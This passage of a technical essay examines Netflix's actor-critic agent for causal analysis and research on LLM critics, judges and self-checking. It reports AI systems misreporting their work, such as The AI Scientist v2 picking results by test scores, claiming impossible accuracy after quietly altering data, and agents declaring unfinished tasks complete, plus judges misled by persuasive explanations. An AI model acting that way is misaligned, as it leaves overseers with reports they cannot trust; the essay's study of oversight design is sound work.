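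The last kind of challenge is that something else may explain the result. Netflix compared two related treatments, A and B, and each had a positive effect on retention when analysed alone. When the actor put both in one model, the effect of B shrank towards insignificance. Chou and colleagues conclude that part of B's apparent effect probably reflects its correlation with A. But few members had received B, so the confidence interval for its effect was wide. A critic should therefore object both to the claim that B keeps members subscribed and to the claim that it has no effect.

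### The Type X case

In the Type X case, where oci-agent's estimate was a quarter of the unaided regression's, the critic flagged poor overlap, a failed placebo test and possible early-adopter bias. The notebook had computed the overlap and placebo results, so a simple rule could have reported both. Early-adopter bias, however, is an explanation of why the groups differ, and the data has no column for it. A language model can supply such an explanation, but early adopters are a common concern with any new product, and a sentence about them in the playbook would probably have had the same effect.

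The playbook's answer to poor overlap was to trim, which changes the question as well as the estimate. Let p be the share of members whose propensity is between 0.1 and 0.9. Then

ATE = p × ATO + (1 − p) × (average effect on everyone else)

The trimmed data allow an estimate of the ATO but provide almost no information about the last term. In the invented example of 1,000 members above, p was 0.08 and the ATO was 5 points. The trimmed analysis is compatible with an effect across all members of 0.4 points, if Type X did nothing for the other 92%, or of 5 points, if it helped them just as much.

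The analyst may therefore report that Type X raised retention by about 5 points among members who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to try it, but not that a campaign aimed at everyone would do the same. The critic should also describe these members, for example by how much they watch, because a manager can't act on a range of propensities.

Trimming changes which people are studied, and the LaLonde data show how far that can move the true answer. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* trimmed the nonexperimental samples and kept a matching experimental sample as a benchmark for each. For the same experiment and outcome, the experimental gain was $1,794 in the full data, $306 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) for the people left after trimming against the PSID group, and $1,911 for those left after trimming against the CPS group.

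This also matters for the fourfold gap between the two Type X estimates, because Chou and colleagues don't report how much of it comes from the change of population. A critic could have proposed also running the original regression on the trimmed members only. If that run had also given a quarter of the original effect, most of the gap would come from the choice of members.

The failed placebo test is harder to deal with. The Type X estimate could be biased even though it was stable across a wide range of trimming limits. In the LaLonde data, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* used ten estimators to test whether training affected 1975 earnings, which preceded the training. All ten gave large negative estimates with both survey groups. Trimming made these estimates more stable, but they remained significantly different from zero.

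Neither InfoQ nor Chou and colleagues report a placebo result for the trimmed Type X sample, so the evidence that the regression overstated the effect is stronger than the evidence that the smaller figure is correct.

### The certification test

Chou and colleagues also tested whether the critic's grades identify the more reliable estimates. They drew three datasets from each of the 77 recipes that generated the ACIC data and ran the notebook on all 231. The critic then graded each estimate from its diagnostics, marking 192 satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory. The satisfactory estimates had significantly lower error, and their confidence intervals contained the true effect at a rate closer to the intended 95%.

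This is good evidence that the grades are informative, but how informative depends on how the competition's organisers built the data. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, took real traits from a study of some 55,000 pregnancies and simulated the treatment and the outcome. They made sure that every treated case had comparable untreated cases, but not the reverse. As a result, the data generally support an estimate of the effect on the treated, but an estimate of the ATE can be badly wrong. Netflix had the critic grade ATE estimates because otherwise too few diagnostics would have failed.

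The test therefore mostly measures whether the critic notices poor overlap. This is useful because poor overlap was the central problem in the Type X case, but it is also the fault for which the notebook has an explicit check. Dorie and colleagues built no unmeasured confounding into any dataset, so the test can't show whether a critic would miss it. They explain that realistic hidden confounding would have required them to invent a scientific account of how the simulated treatment and outcome relate to the other traits. Without such an account, subject knowledge is of little use, and a critic that knows why viewing habits matter more than screen size can't apply that knowledge here.

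The published result compares the two groups only as wholes, so it doesn't show how many of the 39 refusals were false alarms. Root mean squared error, the measure used, squares each miss before averaging, so a few bad estimates can dominate it. Suppose that 36 of the refused estimates missed by 0.05 and three missed by 1, while all 192 accepted ones missed by 0.05. The refused group would have an error of about 0.28, more than five times that of the accepted group, even though 36 of its 39 estimates were as good as the accepted ones. Coverage, which counts every dataset equally, was also worse among the refused estimates, which makes a case this extreme less likely. A table of verdicts against the size of each miss would show how many refusals were false alarms.

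On the disguised job-training data with the PSID comparison group, the critic withheld certification in all but one replication because overlap was very poor. The median error was 52%, so these refusals seem right. They also show that the critic doesn't simply approve whatever the full workflow produces.

The CPS group would be a more revealing test, but Chou and colleagues report no verdicts for it. Several standard estimators come close to $1,794 with these data, yet the placebo test fails. A critic would have to either reject a number that happens to be about right or certify it on inadequate evidence. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* warns that the match may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence" in their methods. An analyst with a new question has no experiment to compare with, so refusal seems the better verdict, even though a score based only on accuracy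 would count it as a mistake.

### Whether the critic adds anything to the checks

A short program could attempt the same certification task, for example by rejecting any analysis in which a standardized difference stays above 0.2 after weighting or more than a set share of propensities lies outside 0.1 to 0.9. No published study compares such a rule with oci-agent's critic on the same diagnostics or runs the workflow without the critic, so the critic's grades could be informative only because the diagnostics are. Anthropic has measured a gain from adding a review step to its own data agent, but that result doesn't show how much Netflix's critic contributes to a causal analysis.

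*Agentic4PDM* (2026), on an agent that diagnoses faults in industrial machinery, includes the kind of comparison that is missing. It separately counts the errors that the agent corrected in the predictions of ordinary fitted models and the new errors that it introduced. It also tests fixed combinations of the same initial evidence. Neither those combinations nor the best single measurement for each dataset matched the performance of the full workflow. However, that agent gains from choosing which measurements to use in each case. Netflix's critic begins with a standard set of diagnostics, so its advantage may be smaller.

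The choice of test data would matter as much as the choice of baseline. On a 2018 ACIC dataset, Chou and colleagues found that a model given only a prompt had an error of 0.059, against 0.103 for oci-agent. The true effects were close to zero, and so were the prompted model's estimates. They then built a dataset with larger effects, on which oci-agent was the most accurate. To compare a critic with a threshold rule, researchers would need cases where the two should disagree, such as a small imbalance in a trait that strongly predicts the outcome, or a report whose numbers are sound but whose summary claims too much.

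Neither a rule nor a critic can detect every unmeasured confounder from the diagnostics. For example, LaLonde's original sample of men lacks their 1974 earnings. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* reports that once overlap is sufficient, most modern estimators agree fairly closely on these data. Most of their estimates are negative, although the experiment found an earnings gain of about $886. A critic that treated good overlap and agreement between methods as proof would wrongly accept the claim that the program reduced earnings.

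A placebo test on 1975 earnings gives a warning in this case, but only because the data include earnings from before the programme. The critic can suggest an unrecorded trait, such as perseverance, to the principal, but can't measure it from the notebook.

Confidence that no such trait matters has to come largely from knowing how people came to receive the treatment. The same paper describes a study of how prize size affected the later earnings of Massachusetts lottery players in the 1980s. Chance played a large part in how much each player won, and the data included six years of earnings from before the win. The placebo tests strongly supported the comparison. But members decided for themselves whether to try Type X, so even a grade of "fully satisfactory" would depend on the principal's list of confounders being close to complete.

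## Why the critic is kept separate from the actor

The critic is kept separate from the actor because whatever caused the actor's mistake may still affect its review of the result. For example, a model that treats linear regression as a sensible way to study Type X is unlikely to flag one as a mistake. Instructing the actor to check its own work would be simpler and takes little extra work, since the actor already has the data, the plan and a record of what it has tried, but it would not remove this problem.

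*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models could improve their answers without outside information. On reasoning tasks, the models struggled to correct themselves and sometimes did worse after trying. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction can work with reliable outside feedback or with large-scale fine-tuning (further training for the purpose). Models have improved a great deal since then, but experiments from 2026 still found the problem, and one measured how large it is.

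### How much more readily a model accepts its own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. Each model answered the questions, then judged each of its answers in a new session, without the conversation that produced the answer. It saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, but not the correct one. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers.

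That figure alone could mean that the models are lenient with every model's answers. The team therefore had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model wrote them, in 122,364 judgments. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing its errors are to all judges. All six models still accepted their own errors more readily than the other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

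An odds ratio compares odds, p / (1 − p), rather than probabilities. Suppose a critic accepts 40% of the wrong answers that other models produce. The odds of acceptance are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. An own-error odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 1.33, and the probability becomes 1.33 / 2.33, or 57%. In general, if p is the acceptance rate for other models' errors and OR is the odds ratio,

acceptance rate for own errors = OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p)

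Applying the lowest ratio that Jin and colleagues measured raises 40% to 61%, and applying the highest raises it to 85%. A critic that accepts 40% of wrong analyses stops 60 out of every 100, while one that accepts 57% stops 43.

This conversion is approximate, because the measured ratios apply to a given question and the average over easy and hard questions changes somewhat less. A smaller experiment in the same paper measured the difference directly. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

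The models also favoured their own correct answers, by about 10 points, so part of the effect is a general preference for their own output. The preference was stronger for wrong answers on average, but the difference was 26 points for one model and slightly negative for two others. Jin and colleagues don't establish the cause, which could be a shared blind spot, a familiar style of answer or something else about the model. Each review took place in a fresh context, so the cause can't be the memory of having written the answer.

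The 71% figure isn't a reliable estimate for data analysis. In a side comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, and larger models may do better on both. The models' preference for their own errors seems more likely to carry over because every model tested showed it, though the experiment involved no data analysis.

### Degrees of separation

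An organisation can separate the critic from the actor to different degrees. The table sets out what each degree removes and what it leaves.

| Critic | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Second prompt in the same session | The risk that nobody looks at the work again | The actor's reasoning, which the critic still has in view, and everything below |
| Same model, fresh context | The conversation that led to the answer | Misconceptions and preferences that the model acquired in training |
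| Different model, same provider | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors from data and methods that the provider uses for all its models |
| Different provider | Errors peculiar to one provider's training | Errors that are common in the public text both providers train on |
| Deterministic checker | Reliance on a model's judgement for that check | Every error that the check doesn't test for |

A second prompt in the same session can be an effective check. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and secretly replaced one result from their calculation tools with a plausible wrong value. Without an extra check, Haiku 4.5 solved 72% of the tampered problems and the stronger Sonnet 5 solved 81%. When a prompt in the same session required the models to check their work before submitting it, both solved every tampered problem.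 When the models could instead choose to call a reviewer with a fresh context, Haiku solved 79% and Sonnet 80%.

These numbers are only weak evidence against fresh contexts, because the models called the fresh reviewer in just 7 of 54 tampered trials, and the final answer was correct in all seven. The experiment therefore compares a compulsory check with an optional one, and we can infer little from it about which reviewer is better. The practical lesson is that the critic should be a fixed step in the workflow rather than a service the actor may call when unsure.

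The setting also favoured the same-session check. The error came from a tool, so the model had no faulty reasoning of its own to overlook. Because the tampering affected only one call, a model could recover the right value by repeating the calculation, as happened in 11 of the 55 trials with the compulsory check. Many of the problems were also easy enough to do without the tool. By contrast, an analyst agent that has misunderstood which members count as triers will get the same wrong number however often it runs the query.

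A model's own mistakes were harder to fix in Richardson's *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), which studies a task much closer to data analysis. A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini write queries for 800 questions across eight databases and counted a query as correct if it returned the same result as a human-written one. The original queries were correct 45.1% of the time. Richardson then had the same model review each query and revise it if necessary. Accuracy rose to 46.8%, a net gain of about 14 queries.

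The review did not improve the queries much, but the model stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 99% of the revised queries, although more than half were wrong. Someone who used that confidence to decide which answers to check would check almost none.

**A fresh context** at least means that the critic doesn't start from the actor's justification of every choice. But all of the odds ratios above come from fresh contexts, so a fresh context alone doesn't remove the own-error effect. Neither the mathematics experiment nor the medical one compares a fresh context with a second prompt in the same session while holding everything else equal, so the case for a fresh context rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

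An organisation could go further and have the same model solve the problem again without seeing the first answer. Jin and colleagues tried this on questions that the model had answered wrongly, and 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a sample of about 1,500 such questions, only 8% of the new answers were correct. Comparing the two answers was a worse check than asking the model directly, because it accepted about 90% of the wrong answers. Like the near-identical wrong patches in *Confident and Wrong*, these results suggest that agreement between two runs of one model is weak evidence that either is right.

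Asking a narrower question helped more. In MirageCheck, a method from Jin and colleagues, the model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one. A fresh session of the same model looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and another session decides which answer the observation supports. MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that formed its view before seeing the answer. The average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones was still only about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

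The equivalent for Type X would be to ask the critic "Did triers and non-triers watch similar amounts before March?" instead of "Is this analysis sound?" The notebook contains a number that answers the narrower question, and the critic can read that number even if it shares the actor's tendency to use regression.

Using a different model as the critic removes errors peculiar to the actor's model, but it usually changes other things too. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports the maker's own tests of Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. In 400 spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 edited the workbook, a spreadsheet program recalculated it, and a small model trained for the purpose compared the recalculated values with what the task asked for. The small model flagged eight workbooks, all of which were wrong, and Opus repaired six.

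When Opus did the comparison itself, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar reports that Opus tended to rationalise cells it had just written instead of flagging them. In a separate test using questions with made-up premises, the same kind of swap lowered the system's rate of correctly rejecting those premises by 4 to 5 percentage points.

These results are consistent with the case for separation, but the evidence is weak. Each swap was tested in a single run, and a difference of four tasks in 400 could easily be chance. The small model was also a specialist, so its training may explain the gain better than its independence does. A third run, with a general-purpose model from another provider as the checker, would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but Dastidar reports none. Leni beat a published score for Opus alone by 11 percentage points, and the whole check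 accounted for only 1.5 of them.

A specialist checker can also work less well when the data change. Richardson trained several models to judge queries and measured how often they rated a correct query above an incorrect one (the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The models scored about 0.77 to 0.80 on databases from their training but only about 0.66 on new ones, where GPT-4o scored 0.71 with no special training. A company that adds tables every month would need to keep retraining its specialist.

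Using a judge from a different provider made little difference on its own in Richardson's tests. The table shows how well each judge distinguished correct from incorrect queries written by GPT-4o-mini.

| Judge | Relation to the model that wrote the queries | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Same model | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o | Stronger model, same provider | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Different provider | 0.776 |
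| GPT-4o and Claude combined | Two providers | 0.822 |

Moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised the score by 0.046, and switching to Claude added only 0.006. Much of the first gain could come from GPT-4o being a better model. In a further test, GPT-4o-mini had more difficulty judging queries written by GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger SQL writer, even though the queries weren't its own. Richardson advises using a judge at least as strong as the generator. An organisation that chooses a weak critic from another company to save money may gain nothing.

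The two providers' scores aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's come from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", while Claude stated a percentage. An OpenAI judge that also stated its probability scored 0.709. The clearest benefit came from combining the two providers' judges, which often made different mistakes. At one setting, the combined judge accepted only the 27% of queries it rated most likely to be correct, and 24% of those were still wrong.

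A deterministic checker gives the same output for the same input, regardless of what answer anyone expects. In the Leni tests, the software that wrote the formulas couldn't calculate them, so Opus never saw their results. LibreOffice, an ordinary spreadsheet program, calculated them and exposed some whose values differed from what Opus had expected. Rereading the formulas would not have supplied those values.

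A language model still had to compare the recalculated values with the task, and it missed 32 of the 40 wrong workbooks. Dastidar thinks fixed rules would have caught many of these, although nobody had yet examined them one by one.

A deterministic check is also useless if it tests the wrong thing. Richardson tried the most obvious check on a query, whether it runs and returns rows, and it scored 0.5, no better than guessing. In a small test by Jin and colleagues, models judged whether an outlined region lay in, for example, the left or right half of an image. Giving them the region's horizontal position raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%, while its vertical position, which was equally accurate but irrelevant, didn't help.

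Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends using deterministic checks wherever possible and, if a model must judge, choosing a different model from the one that did the work. Macedo also classified 50 published "loops", reusable instructions that let a coding agent work until a check is satisfied. Half relied mainly on a deterministic check and 22% on a model's judgement.

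### Why two different models can share a blind spot

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes even though they share no weights (the numbers that training adjusts), because companies train them on much of the same public text, including textbooks, forum answers and published code. If most examples of "does this feature keep customers?" go straight to a regression, both models can learn to treat that as the normal method. An analyst running on one model then proposes a regression, and a critic running on the other doesn't flag it.

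Models also learn from each other's output. Leni's small checker may not be fully independent of Claude, even though it started from an open model by Alibaba. The written reasoning in its training data came from Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose spreadsheets it checks, so it may have picked up some of Claude's habits. The labels came from the most reliable source available for each task, which should limit this effect.

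Adding critics helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose that out of 100 wrong analyses, 30 rest on a misconception that every available model shares, so every critic accepts them. Each critic also accepts 20% of the other 70, independently of the others. One critic then lets 44 wrong analyses through. If two critics both have to approve an analysis, 33 get through, and with three critics, about 31 do. If the critics' errors were entirely unrelated, two critics that each accept 44% of wrong analyses would let only 19 through.

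Richardson's judges seem to fall between these extremes. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.43, and Richardson takes this as a sign that they make different errors. Two good judges will agree somewhat because both are often right. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves, two judges this accurate with unrelated errors would have a correlation of about 0.2 and a combined score of about 0.85. The actual correlation was 0.43 and the combined score was 0.82, so the judges seem to share some of their errors, but far from all.

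Some errors don't depend on how a model was trained. If Netflix never recorded a confounder, critics from five providers would all lack data on it, so their agreement wouldn't show whether it had biased the analysis.

### The case for an agent that checks itself

By contrast, *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a single agent, running on GPT-5.2 in January 2026, that evaluates its own progress. If an intermediate result looks wrong, for example because a faulty join between two tables returned no rows, the agent looks for the cause, changes its approach and tries again. It keeps the full context and carries what it has learned from one step to the next. The post mentions no separate critic.

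An agent that checks its own work can fix a broken join before it builds ten more steps on it, while a critic that reads only the finished notebook would find the problem late. The agent also still has its reasons for rejecting a table an hour ago, so it doesn't have to explain them to a reviewer or argue about them again. That context is hard to rebuild at OpenAI because the company has 70,000 datasets, many of them similar. In one example from the post, the agent had been working for over 22 minutes on a question about daily users without saved memory, but finished the same question in 82 seconds with it.

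Context can also prevent a wrong conclusion. In another example, a user asked why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent traced the dip to a logging fault that began in November. A critic without information about the fault would probably have accepted a report that usage had fallen.

But the agent investigates when a result looks wrong, and silent errors produce results that look plausible. Xu and colleagues themselves list many-to-many joins among the faults that can silently invalidate results. Suppose a company has 1,000 orders of $50 each, or $50,000 in revenue. If a join matches every order to two shipments, the query returns $100,000. An agent that believes each order has one shipment has no reason to doubt that total, and it will still believe this if it keeps its full context.

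OpenAI has independent checks on the agent, but most of them assess the agent as a whole rather than each answer. Employees write reference queries for important questions, and an automated grader compares the agent's queries and results with them during development and in production. For each answer, the agent summarises its assumptions and links to the underlying results, so the user acts as the critic. Xu and colleagues do not report error rates with and without self-checking, so it is unknown how much self-checking helps.

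An organisation can use both designs. An actor that checks its own intermediate results can repair visible faults with little effort, and a separate critic can then examine the finished claims, given enough background to understand them. However, the self-check shouldn't count as a second opinion, and the actor's confident claim to have verified its work shouldn't affect the critic's verdict.

### How separate the critic is in oci-agent

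Chou and colleagues call the actor and the critic "personas" and say that oci-agent runs both in one loop. Neither they nor InfoQ says whether the two run in separate sessions or on different models, so the critic could be anything from a second prompt in the actor's session to a fresh context. The Type X workflow used Sonnet 4.6, so both roles probably ran on that model there. A team that wants to adopt the package should first check the public code to see how the two roles are run.

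The clearest separation in oci-agent is between the language model and the notebook, because the critic can read a failed diagnostic no matter which model it runs on. The own-error effect should therefore matter least for problems the notebook measures, such as the poor overlap in the Type X data.

Sharing a model should matter most for choices that the model makes itself when it writes the specification. Suppose the actor wrongly adjusts for hours watched in April, which Type X may have changed. The balance table might still look fine. If the actor chose that variable because its model tends to classify it as a sensible control, a critic on the same model is more likely to agree. Netflix's certification test wouldn't detect this weakness, because it gave the critic few choices by an actor to question.

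A team could test for it by having Sonnet and another provider's model each write specifications in its own way, planting errors of this kind in them, and giving all the specifications to both models to review. The test should also include mistakes that each model made unprompted, since the planted errors wouldn't be the models' own. If each model's own mistakes were caught more often by the other model than by itself, the team would have good reason to pay for a second provider.

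## What the critic may inspect, and what it should not see or change

A critic, however independent, can only find errors that leave some trace in the material it receives. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit research projects that other AI systems had carried out, from the first idea to the finished paper. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the experiment logs.

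### Why the finished paper isn't enough

The projects came from two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which devise machine-learning methods, test them and write up the results. Luo and colleagues invented a task for them, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no model could know the answers from its training. The auditor looked for four flaws:

- Inappropriate benchmark selection: the system tests its method on datasets that make it look good, such as easy ones.
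- Data leakage: test data get into the training data, so the test score overstates how well the method would do on new cases.
- Metric misuse: the system reports the measure of success that flatters the method instead of the one that fits the research goal.
- Post-hoc selection bias: the system tries several methods on the test data and reports only the best result. This is a form of selective reporting.

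For each flaw, the team assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, and asked the auditor whether each project had it. Where a flaw was rare or absent, as with leakage and metric misuse, the team added it by hand. The table shows how often the auditor caught projects with the flaw and how often it wrongly flagged ones without the flaw.

| Flaw | Caught, paper only | Wrongly flagged, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | Wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
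|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones when it had only the paper. Giving it the logs and code as well raised its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of flawed projects the auditor catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

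Selective reporting is hard to see in a finished text because the text can be accurate. Suppose the actor produces ten estimates, first counting members as users of Type X if they used it on at least one day, then on at least two days, and so on up to ten. It reports only the largest estimate: "Members who used Type X on at least six days were 5 points more likely to stay." An actor that had run only the six-day version would write the same sentence. The critic can't tell the two reports apart by reading them, although the largest of ten estimates is probably partly due to chance. It needs to see the other nine runs, which only a run log contains.

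AI systems do select results by their test scores. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 sets of five finished experiments, ranked by their results on training and validation data, and reversed the test results so that the worst method had the best test score. The system chose the worst method in 49% of 200 trials. It never did so when the test results agreed with the training and validation results.

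A paper can also leave out which data the system used. In another experiment, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so no method could honestly exceed 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. It had often cut down the supplied dataset or made up its own, and the papers sometimes omitted this.

The gain from 51% to 74% may not carry over to other settings. To plant leakage, the team edited the code and changed the logs to match, but it doesn't mention changing the papers, so they may have contained no clue. The auditor also received the logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Half of the projects were flawed. If only 10 in 100 were, an auditor with the same error rates would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90. A newer model might do better with the same material.

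If oci-agent's critic sees only the last executed notebook, it can't tell whether the actor tried nine other definitions of "using Type X" first.

### What each material is good for

The table lists what an organisation could give the critic in a case like Type X. Each item can expose some errors but also has a drawback.

| Material | Errors it can expose | Bias, cost or privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
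| Question and plan | The actor answered a different question or dropped a confounder that the principal had listed | The critic may take the plan's own omissions for granted |
| Raw data | Duplicate rows, wrong units, missing groups of members | Personal data enter another model session, and millions of rows are slow and expensive to read |
| Code | Leakage, faulty joins, steps that differ from the write-up | Comments may argue for the actor's choices, and points of style can distract |
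| Executed output | Failed diagnostics, unexpected sample sizes | It usually includes the estimate and may show rows about individuals |
| Run log | Selective reporting, data that the actor replaced or cut | Important lines get lost in a long log, and an incomplete log gives false reassurance |
| Actor's reasoning | Misread columns, assumptions that nobody checked | A plausible argument may persuade the critic to accept a wrong result |
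| Written report | Claims broader than the evidence, missing caveats | It can be accurate and still omit abandoned runs |
| Headline estimate | An impossible size, or a number that the report misquotes | It may sway the critic's view of the design |

The critic rarely needs the raw rows. For instance, it can check whether a join has duplicated members using only the number of rows and the number of distinct members. Totals and averages are safer to share than rows, but they can still reveal one person's data. In the invented example of 1,000 members, only one devoted fan didn't try Type X, so the average outcome for devoted fans who didn't try it is that one person's outcome.

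The material must also be exactly what the actor used. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested what a language-model judge needs to find errors in an answer. Giving it the source material behind the answer raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. When the judge instead received an equally long document that looked relevant but was the wrong one, its false positives on error-free answers rose from an average of 12.4 each to 20.9. In a company with thousands of similar tables, the critic could easily receive the description of the wrong one. Stating the requirements reduced false positives the most, which is a good reason to show the critic the principal's plan.

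A run log helps only if it is complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges used a record to check whether documents were up to date. When the record had gaps, they still relied on it and missed errors that they had caught from the texts alone. Judges based on Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these errors again when they were warned that the record was incomplete, or when a note presented it as less authoritative. But they also raised the false alarms that the record had prevented. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to ignoring it, instead of weighing each entry against the texts.

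A warning is therefore a poor substitute for a complete log. The software that starts each run should write the log, so that it includes every run, whether or not the actor mentions it.

### The actor's reasoning

The actor's explanation of its choices can lead the critic to drop a correct objection, even though it looks like useful context. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this by having 14 models that can judge images as well as text assess answers with and without an explanation. A plain, plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average. Explanations written to persuade lowered it by 12.5 points, so an actor that makes an honest mistake may mislead a critic as much as one that tries to manipulate it.

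Judges also reversed verdicts they had been sure of when they saw an explanation. Of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% when given a plausible explanation, but only 10% when given an empty one that offered no support for the answer.

Tools that let the critic check the facts don't remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected a migration of data from one database to another. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work. That judge deferred to the note and failed the migration with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99.

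The author's identity can change a critic's verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges ranked work labelled as an expert's highest, followed by work labelled simply as human, then work labelled as a language model's. They rarely mentioned the label in their written reasons, so a principal who reads the critic's report wouldn't notice its influence. Removing the name of the analyst or model before review is easy.

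The judging procedure also affects how closely verdicts follow the label attached to the work. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), every model had the maximum value on a measure of this effect under the baseline procedure. An alternative procedure brought most of these values close to zero.

The analyst's reasoning may contain facts the critic needs, but the critic can receive those facts without the argument built on them. For example, a logging fault caused the apparent dip in connector use at OpenAI. The analyst can tell the critic that connector logging failed from November and cite the incident record, so that the critic can check the claim. The critic should then decide for itself whether the dip is harmless.

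The evidence for withholding the actor's reasoning is still limited. The 14-model experiment didn't involve statistical analysis, and no published study seems to compare critics of a data analysis with and without the actor's reasoning. The critic also has to accept correct analyses, and an explanation may keep it from rejecting one that is correct but unusual. A cautious arrangement is to have the critic record its objections before reading the actor's reasoning. If it then withdraws an objection, the principal can see why.

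### The headline estimate

The estimate doesn't affect whether the comparison between triers and non-triers is fair. But a critic that sees a welcome result, such as a gain of 5 points, may treat a slightly failed placebo test as a minor caveat. If the estimate had been a loss of 5 points, the critic might have seen the same failure as a good reason to reject the analysis.

The closest evidence is about scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared the scores models gave with and without information about an earlier evaluation, and concluded that earlier scores make new ones less independent. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, a related study found that warning the judges didn't reduce the total anchoring effect. But an estimate of retention isn't a quality score, so the effect on a critic of data analysis could be weaker or stronger.

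The critic will need the estimate eventually, because it can't otherwise check what the report claims. An absurd number is also one of the best signs that something went wrong. A two-stage review would probably keep most of the benefit:

1. The critic reads the plan, the specification, the covariate balance, the overlap and the placebo result, and records a verdict on the design.
2. It then receives the estimate, the sensitivity analysis and the written report, and judges the claims.

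The sensitivity analysis belongs in the second stage because it repeats the estimate under other settings. Netflix's template would need to save its results in two parts for this to work.

### A fixed package of evidence

A system can give the critic the same kinds of evidence every time, instead of giving it everything or letting the actor choose. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) built an agent of this kind to install tools that examine software, for example to find bugs, and run them on real programs. Agents often declare such a task finished when they have only shown that the tool starts.

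When this agent declares success, the system gives a judge summaries of each stage (including commands that failed), the latest output and the locations of the result files. The judge runs on the same model as the agent but doesn't see the conversation or the agent's reasoning. It checks whether the tool examined the right program and produced the expected kind of output. If either check fails, the agent receives the reason and continues working.

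Using DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent completed 31 of 35 tasks with this judge and 24 without it, according to a human check. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it completed 28. Bouzenia and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain comes from the evidence and the separate context rather than from using a different model. But each version ran only once, and the three-task difference between the judges could be chance. They also didn't test a judge that saw both the evidence and the agent's reasoning, so the experiment supports having the judge review evidence but doesn't show whether withholding the reasoning helps.

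Their agent also uses fixed code to shorten long logs. The code keeps the first and last 1,000 characters of each output, plus any line that matches one of 70 known failure patterns. When the agent received the full output instead, confirmed successes fell from 31 to 18, because important messages got lost among hundreds of irrelevant lines. A critic reading a long run log would probably have the same difficulty. Fixed code is also safer than a summary by the actor, because the actor might leave out the runs that count against its conclusion.

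For Type X, the package could contain the plan, the specification, the diagnostics, the number of members left after each filter, and a list of all runs with their settings. Because the format is fixed, the actor can't drop an awkward item. But any fixed format omits whatever its designers didn't think of, so the critic should be able to ask for more.

### An evaluator that queries the source systems

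A package still consists largely of material the actor produced. If the actor's extract lost a week of cancellations, the counts in the package could all agree with each other and still be wrong. An out-of-band evaluator avoids this by reading the databases and other source systems itself.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested how much this access matters. An agent edited a website's sign-up pages over six rounds, and simulated visitors determined the number of sign-ups. The agent claimed that every change was an improvement. A stronger model then judged each change from the files, a comparison with the previous version and its own earlier verdicts, but without the number of sign-ups.

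Over three repetitions, this judge accepted nine changes, four of which had reduced sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight that had increased them. Its reasons were sensible. For instance, it accepted customer testimonials near the sign-up button, but these put visitors off by slowing the page down or making it longer.

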